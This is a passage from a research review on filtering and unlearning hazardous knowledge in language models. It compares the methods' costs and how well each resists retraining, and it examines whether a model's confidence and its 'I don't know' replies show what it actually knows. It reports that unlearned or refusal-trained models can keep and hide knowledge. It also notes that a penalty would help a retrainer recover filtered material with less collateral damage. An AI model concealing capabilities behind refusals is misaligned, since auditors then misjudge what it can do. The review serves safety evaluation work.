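where p(v) is the English-only model's probability for token *v*, q(v) is the copying model's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. D is zero when the two agree exactly. It fell almost to zero, so the bilingual model now behaved as if it had never read Korean.

When the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the former bilingual model learned it much faster. A new network with random starting weights, trained to copy the same probabilities, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Two networks can therefore give nearly identical outputs and still differ in what they have stored. Training on outputs changes the old weights only until the outputs match, and suppressing Korean is enough for that. The new network had no Korean to suppress, and it could learn very little Korean from the English-only model's outputs.

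The practical method replaces the English-only model, which a developer wouldn't have, with a model that has undergone ordinary unlearning. The developer then trains a new network on that model's outputs, which is a form of distillation. In some tests, the new network resisted retraining almost as well as one trained on filtered data. But the result depends on how well the first model was unlearned. Distillation worked less well in an arithmetic test where RMU had left some of the unwanted skill in place and damaged the skills the researchers wanted to keep.

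Unlearning required labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, but training a network from scratch is expensive. To save computation, Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_start = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × noise

Setting α = 0 leaves the unlearned model unchanged. A larger α erases more of the old weights and requires more training to repair the model. β sets the strength of the noise. At the strongest settings, the repaired model was as robust as one retrained on perfectly filtered data and required 60–80% as much computation.

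The method did less well on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. Distillation slowed the return of biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but it lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average. Some other methods offered a similar balance between safety and general ability. The researchers attribute the weaker result to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. That explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that a longer repair would fix the problem in a model of this size.

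### How the methods compare

| Method | Labels needed | Computing cost | Harm to nearby subjects | Recovery compared with filtering | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | Tolerates many missing labels | 5% penalty on general knowledge | Between a weak and a strict filter | About the same | 254 million |
| GRAM | Tolerates half missing | One run for all versions | Not measured separately | About the same | 5 billion |
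| DETER | A broad filter and a precise set for ascent | About 2% more | Slightly more than filtering | 20 times as many tokens | 1 billion |
| Distillation after unlearning | Under 0.01% of the data | 60–80% of a new training run | 4.88% lower on MMLU overall | Close at best | 2 billion |
| False documents | A set of papers to rewrite | Rewriting and a little training | No clear harm or benefit | No reliable gain | 6.9 billion |

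DETER needs two kinds of label, one for filtering and one for gradient ascent, because labeling errors have different consequences in each. Glarou and Jaggi wanted the filter to miss as little medicine as possible. It removed 99% of medical documents, but more than half of what it removed was not medical. For gradient ascent, including a non-medical document is worse than missing a medical one, because it trains the model against useful text. They therefore chose a set that was 94% medical but included only about half of the medical documents.

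The amounts of retraining needed to recover the filtered knowledge can be compared only within each study. With filtering alone, recovery took 85 million tokens in the Wikipedia experiment but only 0.10 million in the medical one. The unfiltered Wikipedia model had trained on more than 100 million tokens of the same kind of biology article that the researchers used for retraining, so the filtered models had a lot to learn to match it. The unfiltered medical model had no special training on PubMed papers.

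None of these methods is likely to stop a model from using a document that someone pastes into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect masking to be as vulnerable to this as filtering.

For a developer planning a new model, GRAM has the best evidence at scale if labels are incomplete or trusted users need the full version. DETER is more promising for an open-weight release, where the main worry is that others will retrain the model, although its advantage over token filtering may not last. A developer who has already trained a model would have to start again to use either method, which leaves distillation. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so unlearning first would add little cost. But Lee and colleagues only tested distillation into models the same size as the original.

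## Does a model's sense of knowing track what it has read?

Asking a model what it knows would take far less work than testing it on every fact in a filtered or unlearned subject, but the answer is useful only if the model's confidence reflects what it has read. In experiments so far, confidence depends a good deal on whether the name and the kind of question are familiar, and only weakly on whether the particular fact is.

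### Four signals

Suppose someone asks a model who designed the Skerrow lighthouse, and it answers "Edith Vann". A tester could judge how sure the model is from any of these:

- the probability the model gave to the words "Edith Vann"
- agreement between repeated answers, such as the same name in nine attempts out of ten
- stated confidence, which is a number or phrase the model writes when someone asks how sure it is
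- internal features, which are patterns in the activations that respond to familiar or unfamiliar names

A model's stated confidence can differ from how consistently it gives the same answer. A model that learned a mistake from a popular web page might repeat it ten times out of ten, yet give its confidence as only 60%.

When a model gives an answer a high probability, the answer is usually correct. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, asked five models each question 32 times without any source text, and called a fact highly known if at least 85% of the answers were right. Separately, they measured the average probability per token of a single answer. When it was 0.90 or more, over 88% of the facts were highly known, in every model. Part of this is automatic, because a model that gives one answer a probability of 0.95 will produce that answer nearly every time, but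 that alone doesn't make the answer correct.

### Calibration and AUROC

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the actual rate of being right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking instead. It is the chance that a right answer, picked at random, has more confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half:

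AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ × P(c_right = c_wrong)

Suppose a model answers five questions. Its three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and its two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to get more confidence than right ones.

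If the model had given all five answers a confidence of 0.6, it would have been perfectly calibrated, since three of the five were right. But its AUROC would have been 0.5, and the confidences would not have helped anyone decide which answers to check.

Much of the later research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the largest models assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration.

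For open questions, the researchers defined two more quantities. P(True) is the probability a model gives to its own proposed answer being correct. P(IK), for "I know", is a prediction of whether the model will answer correctly, made before it proposes an answer. The researchers trained an extra output to make this prediction. P(IK) rose when the prompt included a text that addressed the question, so it reflected information in the prompt as well as what the model had stored. After training on trivia, it also helped identify the arithmetic and coding questions a model could answer, but it was poorly calibrated on them.

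### Features for familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside Google's Gemma 2 models for signs that a model recognises a name. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and the researchers discarded the rest. They then used sparse autoencoders, the tool Rathi and Radford used to label medical tokens, and gave each feature a score:

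separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

A few features in the middle layers separated the two groups well for all four types of entity. One became active at "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". Another became active at "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and at "20 Angry Men" and "Michael Joordan".

These features also affect what the model does. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the two-billion-parameter chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss without this change. The effects were weaker in the nine-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

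Some of the effect comes from a change in retrieval. Later parts of the network normally draw facts from the position of the name, and strengthening the unknown-name feature made them attend to that position less.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, has a circuit through which familiarity can determine whether it answers a question. Features that lead to a "can't answer" reply are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for known names and known answers suppress them. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name suppresses the default and the model answers "Basketball". The model doesn't know the name Michael Batkin, so the default stays active and it apologises. When researchers artificially activated the known-name features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

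This is only part of the explanation. The researchers had to change the activations by unusually large amounts, and activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

### A famous name with a missing detail

A switch that responds to the name will fail when the model has learned the name but not the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Some of the known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When asked about a less famous researcher, it had declined without any intervention.

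Familiarity doesn't depend on correct information, either. A follow-up on the smaller Gemma model, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, reports that in Arabic the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and that steering the features still worked on this wrong answer.

This complicates filtering. Suppose a filter removes every page that gives the composition of the glass in the Skerrow lighthouse's lens but keeps hundreds of pages about Edith Vann. Her name is familiar, so the model may make up a plausible composition instead of declining to answer. It would have been more likely to decline if the filter had removed the pages about Vann too. This may be why Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models refused health questions more reliably than an unfiltered one.

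An invented answer may do less harm than a true one if the subject is hazardous. But it can mislead a tester by hiding a gap in the model's knowledge or by looking like evidence that the filter missed something.

### Hedging as a habit of writing

A model's stated confidence may not match its internal signals. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a player, film, city or song, it leaned toward "yes" even for ones it didn't know. Strengthening the known-name feature changed this answer only slightly.

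Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, separated the two more cleanly by training a 318-million-parameter model only on Classical Chinese, with no later training as an assistant. They measured its perplexity on descriptions of 92 real historical events, 92 invented ones, and 92 mixed ones, in which a real person did something invented. In one mixed description, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, which he did, and then presents the art of flying. Average perplexity was 31 for the real events, 75 for the invented ones and 133 for the mixed ones. The full descriptions of the real events appeared at most once in the training data, so the model had mostly learned which people and events belong together. A model can therefore assign a low probability to a false detail about a famous person when it reads one, even if it would invent such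 a detail when asked.

The model's writing did not reflect this knowledge. Phrases of doubt appeared in 8.3% of its responses to familiar kinds of question and only 3.5% of its responses to unfamiliar ones. Speakers in classical texts often begin a confident answer with a phrase such as "this foolish minister does not know", and the model reproduced this pattern. The percentages come from seven snapshots of one training run, so the exact difference is uncertain. But hedging also failed to reflect knowledge in seven English and Japanese models without assistant training. Commercial chat models do get this training, and their stated confidence may depend on it as much as on what they know.

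### Does confidence follow fame or the fact?

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared models' confidence with the popularity of the subjects they were asked about. Eight models rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on 200 factual questions. Half the questions were about the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views in a public question set, and half were about those with the fewest.

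Across all the questions, confidence had a correlation of 0.305 with page views. This came entirely from the gap between famous subjects, where models tended to give a 5, and obscure ones, where they tended to give a 3. Among the obscure subjects, the correlation was −0.005. For these subjects, confidence correlated weakly (0.134) with whether the model had answered the same question correctly in an earlier test, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

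The least-viewed subjects are probably all about equally obscure, so page views could predict little within that group. The true link with knowledge may also be stronger than 0.134, because the models gave their ratings while looking at a document that contained a wrong answer. In a third of the trials, the models were instructed to answer from the document alone, so their ratings reflected confidence in the document. The reported statistics suggest that the analysis included those trials. The rating scale was also coarse, and 91% of Gemini's ratings were a 5.

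Models differed in which of the two their confidence followed more closely:

| Model | Correlation with fame | Correlation with knowing the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.384 | 0.387 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.291 | 0.283 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.316 | 0.245 |
| GPT-4o | 0.312 | 0.211 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.234 | 0.132 |

These figures combine famous and obscure subjects. Models know more about famous subjects, so a model whose confidence depended only on a subject's fame would still tend to be more confident when it knew the answer. Claude's equal figures therefore don't show that it can tell which individual facts it knows. Its ratings also depended on the instructions. When told to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors, it often followed the document anyway, with high confidence.

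### Counting the copies

Page views are only a stand-in for how much a model has read. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) used a search index to get exact counts of how often a sentence appears in the training corpora of OLMo-2 and Pythia, two model families whose corpora are public. A sentence from *Moby Dick* might appear 100 times in OLMo-2's corpus and ten times in Pythia's. If exposure has a detectable effect, OLMo-2 should predict that sentence better than Pythia.

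For 747 sentences from six novels, Nik Khah compared two differences:

difference in loss = loss in OLMo-2 − loss in Pythia

difference in exposure = log(OLMo-2 copies + 1) − log(Pythia copies + 1)

Both models read the same sentence, so differences in how easy sentences are to predict mostly don't matter. Nik Khah also compared sentences only with others from the same book, in case one family was better at a particular author's style. The rank correlation was −0.08 for models with about 7 billion parameters and −0.07 for those with about 13 billion, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. The second figure could be due to chance. Exposure accounted for less than 1% of the variation at either size.

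A stronger trace appeared only for famous lines, such as the openings of classic novels, with a median of about 1,200 copies. A test based on loss distinguished these lines from versions with a word changed with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.60 for ordinary sentences. But lines that common in one corpus are also common in the other, so the test can't separate the number of copies from whatever else makes a line famous. The test also included only twelve famous lines. The gap in loss between the famous lines and the altered versions does suggest memorization, because it grew from 0.55 to 0.93 per token as OLMo-2 models grew from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters. The lines were equally famous for every model, so fame alone can't explain the increase.

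The faint trace is consistent with the earlier experiments in which a few hundred exposures taught a fact. Nik Khah measured loss on exact sentences, and a model can learn a fact from many differently worded pages without memorising any of them. The study is better evidence about a shortcut for auditing a filter, which is to check whether the model predicts a hazardous sentence unusually well. The sentence may just be easy to predict, so a good prediction doesn't show that the filter missed a copy.

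### Why two tests of stated confidence disagree

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, found that stated confidence was worse than useless, with AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that it was close to perfect. The two tests had little in common:

| | Mason and Anand | Meyer and colleagues |
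|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 answerable, 100 about invented or unknowable things | 99 real trivia questions, after one exclusion |
| Models | Four open models of 4–8 billion parameters | DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Wrong responses | 24% | 9% and 8% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.28–0.36 | 0.956 and 0.937 |
| AUROC of another signal | 0.757 for the spread of token probabilities | 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement between answers |

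Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. Every trivia question has an answer, and the ones a model gets wrong tend to be obscure. A question about an invented syndrome can consist entirely of familiar medical words, so nothing marks it as unusual. Mason and Anand report that confidence was highest on plausible inventions like this and lower on questions about private matters or the future, which look unanswerable.

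The scoring method may explain some of the rest. Mason and Anand evaluated other signals by how well they separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones, rather than right responses from wrong ones. The models responded correctly 75.8% of the time, so even if they got every answerable question right, they must have handled more than half of the unanswerable ones properly, for instance by replying that no such syndrome exists. A model that was rightly certain of such a reply would make the AUROC worse. Mason and Anand describe their test of stated confidence only briefly, so it isn't clear whether they scored it the same way.

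The spread of token probabilities has a similar weakness. The tokens of an honest refusal can be as predictable as those of a correct answer. For citations, the spread was narrower for invented references than for real ones, because it is easier to make up a reference in a standard format than to produce the details of a real one.

The near-perfect result rests on very few errors. DeepSeek gave 90 right answers and nine wrong ones, which makes 810 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. One more error, with higher confidence than every right answer, would have lowered its AUROC from 0.956 to about 0.86. Mistakes in marking matter for the same reason. When Meyer and colleagues checked the answers marked wrong, they found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Claude's were right and would otherwise have counted as errors. Rewording the request for confidence in the same answer also moved 4–9%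 of answers across a threshold of 0.8.

Agreement between repeated answers did much worse because models repeat their mistakes. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors, all three extra attempts gave the same wrong answer, so a tester who relied on agreement would have accepted them.

Even DeepSeek's stated confidence was less reliable on details about real people. When it wrote five claims about each of 20 people, its confidence averaged 0.92 on the claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.83 on the claims that Wikipedia contradicted. Only five claims were contradicted, but an average of 0.83 is much too high for false statements.

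### The fact, the name or the kind of question?

A model might also predict its own success by estimating how hard a question is in general. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability that had different pretraining data. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own right answers than the other's. Training the predictor on a model's own record instead of the other's also helped slightly. Neither effect should appear if P(IK) reflects only general difficulty, so it must partly reflect what the particular model has learned. But the effects were small, so general difficulty probably accounts for most of the signal.

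The evidence that a model's sense of knowing tracks what it has read is strongest for the name, because changing the familiarity features changes whether the model answers, and weakest for exposure to the individual fact. Answer probability comes closest to tracking the fact, but it reflects how firmly the model holds an answer, not how often it read that answer or whether the answer is true.

None of these studies varied exposure to a fact separately from exposure to the name. A study could do this by training a model on invented biographies, with some people appearing on 1,000 pages that never mention their birthplace and others on 50 pages that all do. If the model were more confident about the birthplaces of the first group, that would show that its confidence tracks exposure to the name rather than to the fact.

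Until someone runs such a test, a developer should not treat a model's "I don't know" as proof that a filter worked, or a confident reply as proof that the filter failed. The developer has to compare the reply with the true answer, which requires someone who knows the hazardous fact.

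## Can a model's sense of its own limits be made reliable?

Training can bring a model's confidence much closer to its accuracy, especially on questions like the ones it trained on. It can also make a model decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. But "I don't know" doesn't prove that a fact is missing from the weights, because suppression, refusal training and an awkwardly worded question can all produce the same reply.

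### Why a base model has to invent facts

A base model, which has only been through pretraining, imitates its training text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that this forces it to invent, or "hallucinate", some facts even if that text contains no errors. Their proof covers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. It uses a slightly different sense of calibration from the previous section, in which a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text, on average, with that same probability.

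Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of arbitrary facts, and 20 million of them state a fact that appears nowhere else in the text. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest don't contain its fact. The next statement from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of stating a fact that isn't in the training text. A calibrated model has to give at least about that much probability to statements that aren't in its training text. Nearly all the plausible ones are false, and the model has no way to distinguish them from the true ones, so most of that probability goes to false statements.

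For at least 99% of possible training sets, the bound is

rate of invention ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × F / H − 7 / √n

Here n is the number of statements, M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n, F is the number of true facts, and H is the number of plausible false ones. The formula assumes that all unseen statements look equally likely to be true. With a million false alternatives for each fact, the last two terms come to 0.001, so a perfectly calibrated model makes up facts at least 19.9% of the time.

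The bound does not explain why models make errors about facts that appear more than once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala point out that most published papers are mentioned in several places, so something else must explain why models make up references. One possible cause is that models often need far more than two exposures to learn a fact.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to questions and to training text that sometimes includes "I don't know". The new bound also works when there are fewer possible wrong answers. A birthday has only 364 wrong dates, so the term 300 × F / H in the original bound equals 0.82, which makes that bound useless. The new bound replaces this term with 2/364. Suppose the training text contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20% of them are the only statement of that person's birthday. A calibrated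 model then gets at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. The paper also describes a calibrated model that gets only about 20% wrong, so the bound can't be much higher.

Filtering can raise the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. Suppose ten pages state each fact in the target domain, and a filter misses 10% of pages at random. Before filtering, no fact appears only once. Afterward, each remaining page has a 0.9⁹, or 39%, chance of being the only one left that states its fact. A calibrated base model would then make up roughly 39% or more of what it states about the domain. Developers should expect a filtered base model to make things up about the removed subject rather than say nothing about it.

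### How a model can avoid inventing

A model that always replies "I don't know" never invents anything. Neither does a program that looks up answers in a fixed list, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise replies "I don't know". The bound doesn't apply to either because neither is calibrated: both give no probability to new statements, although real text contains many.

Pretraining pushes a model toward calibration. If raising the probabilities of all the statements it rates as likely would lower the loss, further training will tend to raise them. Later training has other goals, so it can teach a model to decline to answer more often than people do in the text it imitates. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

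However, developers also want high test scores, and most tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine mark each answer as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, and declining earns nothing. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

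They propose that each test state a confidence target *t* and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when *p*, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the target *t*. With a target of 0.9, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine, so a model that is 80% sure should expect to lose a point by answering. This scoring removes the reward for guessing, but the model still needs a good estimate of *p*.

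### Fine-tuning on facts the model never learned

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers. Whoever writes those answers may know things the model doesn't. The first clear sign that this leads to false answers came from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned a Google model, PaLM 2-S, on factual questions and varied the share whose answers it didn't already know. It learned the unknown answers slowly, and as it did so, its accuracy on other questions fell:

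accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the fine-tuning set made up of facts the model already knew and had learned to answer during fine-tuning, and U is the same share for unknown facts. In the worst case, the researchers trained the model only on unknown facts until it had learned them all. It then correctly answered 56% of the questions it had always got right before, compared with 98% for a model trained for just as long on facts it knew well. Stopping the training early avoided most of this damage.

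Replacing the answers the model didn't know with "I don't know" also helped. When half the fine-tuning examples were unknown to the model, the version trained this way answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right, which is 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong. The version trained on the original answers got 43% right and 57% wrong.

New facts probably cause hallucinations by interfering with stored facts about similar things. Gekhman and colleagues had thought the model was instead learning to give answers with no basis in what it knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in a small Qwen model, which lost about 15 percentage points on facts it had known. They then taught models invented facts about things with either realistic names, such as "Bergadena", or random codes. The realistic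 names caused more forgetting as their number grew, but even a million facts about codes caused almost none. If the model had simply learned to guess, or had run out of capacity, the codes should have caused forgetting too.

Penalising the model for drifting from its own earlier output probabilities cut the loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. This is awkward for filtering, because someone who retrains a filtered model on the missing biology could use the same penalty to prevent most of the damage that retraining might do to its knowledge of neighbouring biology.

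In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent false answers in ordinary assistant training. For each claim in the example answers, they asked the base model five questions, twice each, and deleted the claim if the model couldn't recall it consistently. They then asked the fine-tuned model, which had 4 billion parameters, for biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 56% of its claims, compared with 36% after standard fine-tuning. But it refused to write 252 of the biographies, while the standard model refused 4, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. By the same figures, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. Almost all the refusals were for people about whom the standard model had invented details.

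Developers of filtered models have a particular reason to check their fine-tuning data, because confident answers about the removed subject may restore some of the missing facts and encourage the model to make up others.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Developers can also train confidence directly. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict how much probability they would give to the right option of a multiple-choice question. Before training, the models wrote their confidence as a number, and its correlation with that probability was 0.04. After training, an added output read the prediction from the models' activations, and the correlation was 0.73. Some of the increase may come from reading the activations instead of asking for a number, since the experiment introduced this change and the training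 at the same time.

The trained models relied on two signals. On questions close to the training set, they had learned how well they did on that kind of question. On less familiar questions, their confidence mostly followed how strongly they favoured one option, whether or not it was the right one:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. If a model gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of three others, its consistency is 0.88, although it has only a 1% chance of answering correctly.

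When the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on some areas of medicine and tested it on others, its confidence correlated more closely with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. But when models trained on arithmetic were asked about science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency again.

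This is a serious limit for a developer who trains a model's confidence on harmless subjects and then relies on it in a hazardous one. The confidence may show how consistently the model gives an answer, but it won't reliably identify a false answer that the model gives every time.

ConfTuner trains the model to write an accurate confidence after its answer. In Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, the model gives a probability qᵢ to each number *i* from 0 to 100, and the loss is

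L = Σ qᵢ × (y − i / 100)²

where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on some kind of question. Its average loss is 0.30 if it always writes 100, 0.25 if it writes 50, and 0.21 if it writes 70. The accurate number gives the lowest loss, so the developer never has to supply a correct confidence for each question.

Li and colleagues trained three models on one question set, HotpotQA, and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.04 on new HotpotQA questions and from an average of 0.23 to 0.13 on four other datasets. The gap shrank less for Qwen 2.5 7B, from 0.63 to 0.42 and from 0.31 to 0.25. For the two models other than Qwen, the largest remaining gap was on TruthfulQA, whose questions commonly mislead people. This fits the finding about consistency, since models probably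 hold many false answers to such questions firmly.

### Do models act on their confidence?

Making a model's confidence more reliable matters more if that confidence affects whether the model answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, had GPT-4o answer 1,000 four-option questions, then asked them again with a fifth option for declining. GPT-4o declined 57% of them. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it declined far better than their difficulty or wording did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline.

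To test whether confidence causes this behaviour, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could change. They found the average difference in activations between questions it answered with high and low confidence, then added or subtracted that difference as the model ran. The model declined 66.5% of questions when pushed furthest towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed furthest towards high confidence.

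A model's stated confidence only partly reflects this internal signal. Stated confidence helped predict when each model would decline to answer, but it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did. The activations contained more information than either measure.

The Gemma result also shows that declining is not a reliable sign of ignorance, since the weights and the facts stored in them were the same at both extremes. The wording of the instruction also affected how often Gemma declined. When the researchers told it to decline if its confidence was below a stated level, it declined less than 5% of the time until that level reached 80%. They then tried 20 rewordings, and 13 worked much better, with Gemma declining more than 80% of the time when the stated level was 100%.

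### Why "I don't know" is weak evidence

A model may reply "I don't know" about a fact in its weights because unlearning has suppressed the fact, because fine-tuning has taught it to refuse the subject, or because that particular question doesn't elicit the fact. The last reason is common. For 17% of the facts in their dataset, Gekhman and colleagues found that PaLM 2-S never gave the right answer as its first choice but sometimes produced it when they sampled at random. When they asked what Scott McGrew does for a living, the model's first choices included film director and actor, but one of the random samples was the right answer, journalist.

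In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested what unlearned models report about themselves. They turned WMDP-Bio into open questions and counted how often models refused or admitted uncertainty. The original model did so on 1.9% of the questions, and the model treated with RMU on 1.4%. Blocking the answers therefore didn't make the model more likely to admit that it lacked them. The RMU model made up a description when asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks.

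Fine-tuning the RMU model to reply "I don't know" raised the share of questions it declined to 63%, but it declined both the first question and a simple follow-up only 26% of the time. Another method skips RMU and fine-tunes the original model to give the same reply. That model often declined open questions but did well on the multiple-choice versions, so it still had the knowledge its replies were hiding.

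Some of the apparent admissions of ignorance reflected the option's position rather than uncertainty. When the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option, models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO chose it very often. They chose "I like the weather in California" about as often when that was the fifth option instead. Once the researchers shuffled the options, the NPO model chose the two sentences 19% and 18% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance.

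Gu and colleagues' own method, ReVa, trains the RMU model so that target-domain questions produce activations like those behind its refusals. The resulting model declined 61% of the questions, and 45% both times. This is better for users, who get a consistent refusal instead of a made-up answer. It adds little for an auditor, because the training would presumably produce the same refusals even if the facts were still in the weights. The facts may well still be there, since Deeb and Roger recovered most of the facts they tested from models treated with RMU.

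Comparable tests on filtered models are hard to find. The closest is Rathi and Radford's experiment on health questions, but they trained their models to refuse, so the experiment doesn't show what a filtered model would report about itself without that training.

A simple calculation shows how little a trained reply can tell a developer. Suppose a fact has an even chance of being in the weights, and the model replies "I don't know" 90% of the time if the fact is absent and 60% of the time if it is present. After one such reply, the chance that the fact is present is

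0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4

The reply has lowered it only from 50% to 40%. Asking again would help little if the model repeats the refusal out of habit.

### Comparing self-report with other audits

An auditor can also train a small classifier on the model's activations, which researchers call probing, or fine-tune the model briefly and see what comes back. All three audits can fail in both directions:

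| Audit | What the auditor needs | How it can miss a fact | How it can wrongly find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Questions | Refusal, suppression or an unhelpful question | The model is sure of an invention |
| Probing | Activations and true answers | The classifier can't read how the model stores the fact | The classifier picks up clues in the answers |
| Brief fine-tuning | Weights, training text and a control model | Too little training, or a badly damaged model | The training teaches the fact or a test-taking habit |

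Probing can find facts that never appear in a model's answers, as it did in *Inside-Out*. But the results on confidence training suggest that a classifier trained on harmless subjects to predict whether the model will be right may only measure how settled the model's answers are in the target domain. It is safer to have the classifier compare the true answer with plausible false ones, although the auditor then needs the hazardous answers.

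For an open-weight model, brief fine-tuning is the most relevant of the three, because anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it. But it takes more work and requires a control model and separate sets of facts for retraining and testing, as in Deeb and Roger's experiments.

Self-report is still useful as a first check. If a model gives a correct hazardous detail that would be hard to guess, the auditor knows the removal failed and can skip the more demanding tests. If the model declines, the auditor still has to run them.

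Researchers could test how reliably a refusal indicates missing knowledge by running all three audits on the same filtered and unlearned models, using invented facts so they can control how often a model sees each one. If the facts a model reports not knowing are also the slowest to return during retraining, developers could use self-reports to decide which parts of a domain to test more thoroughly.
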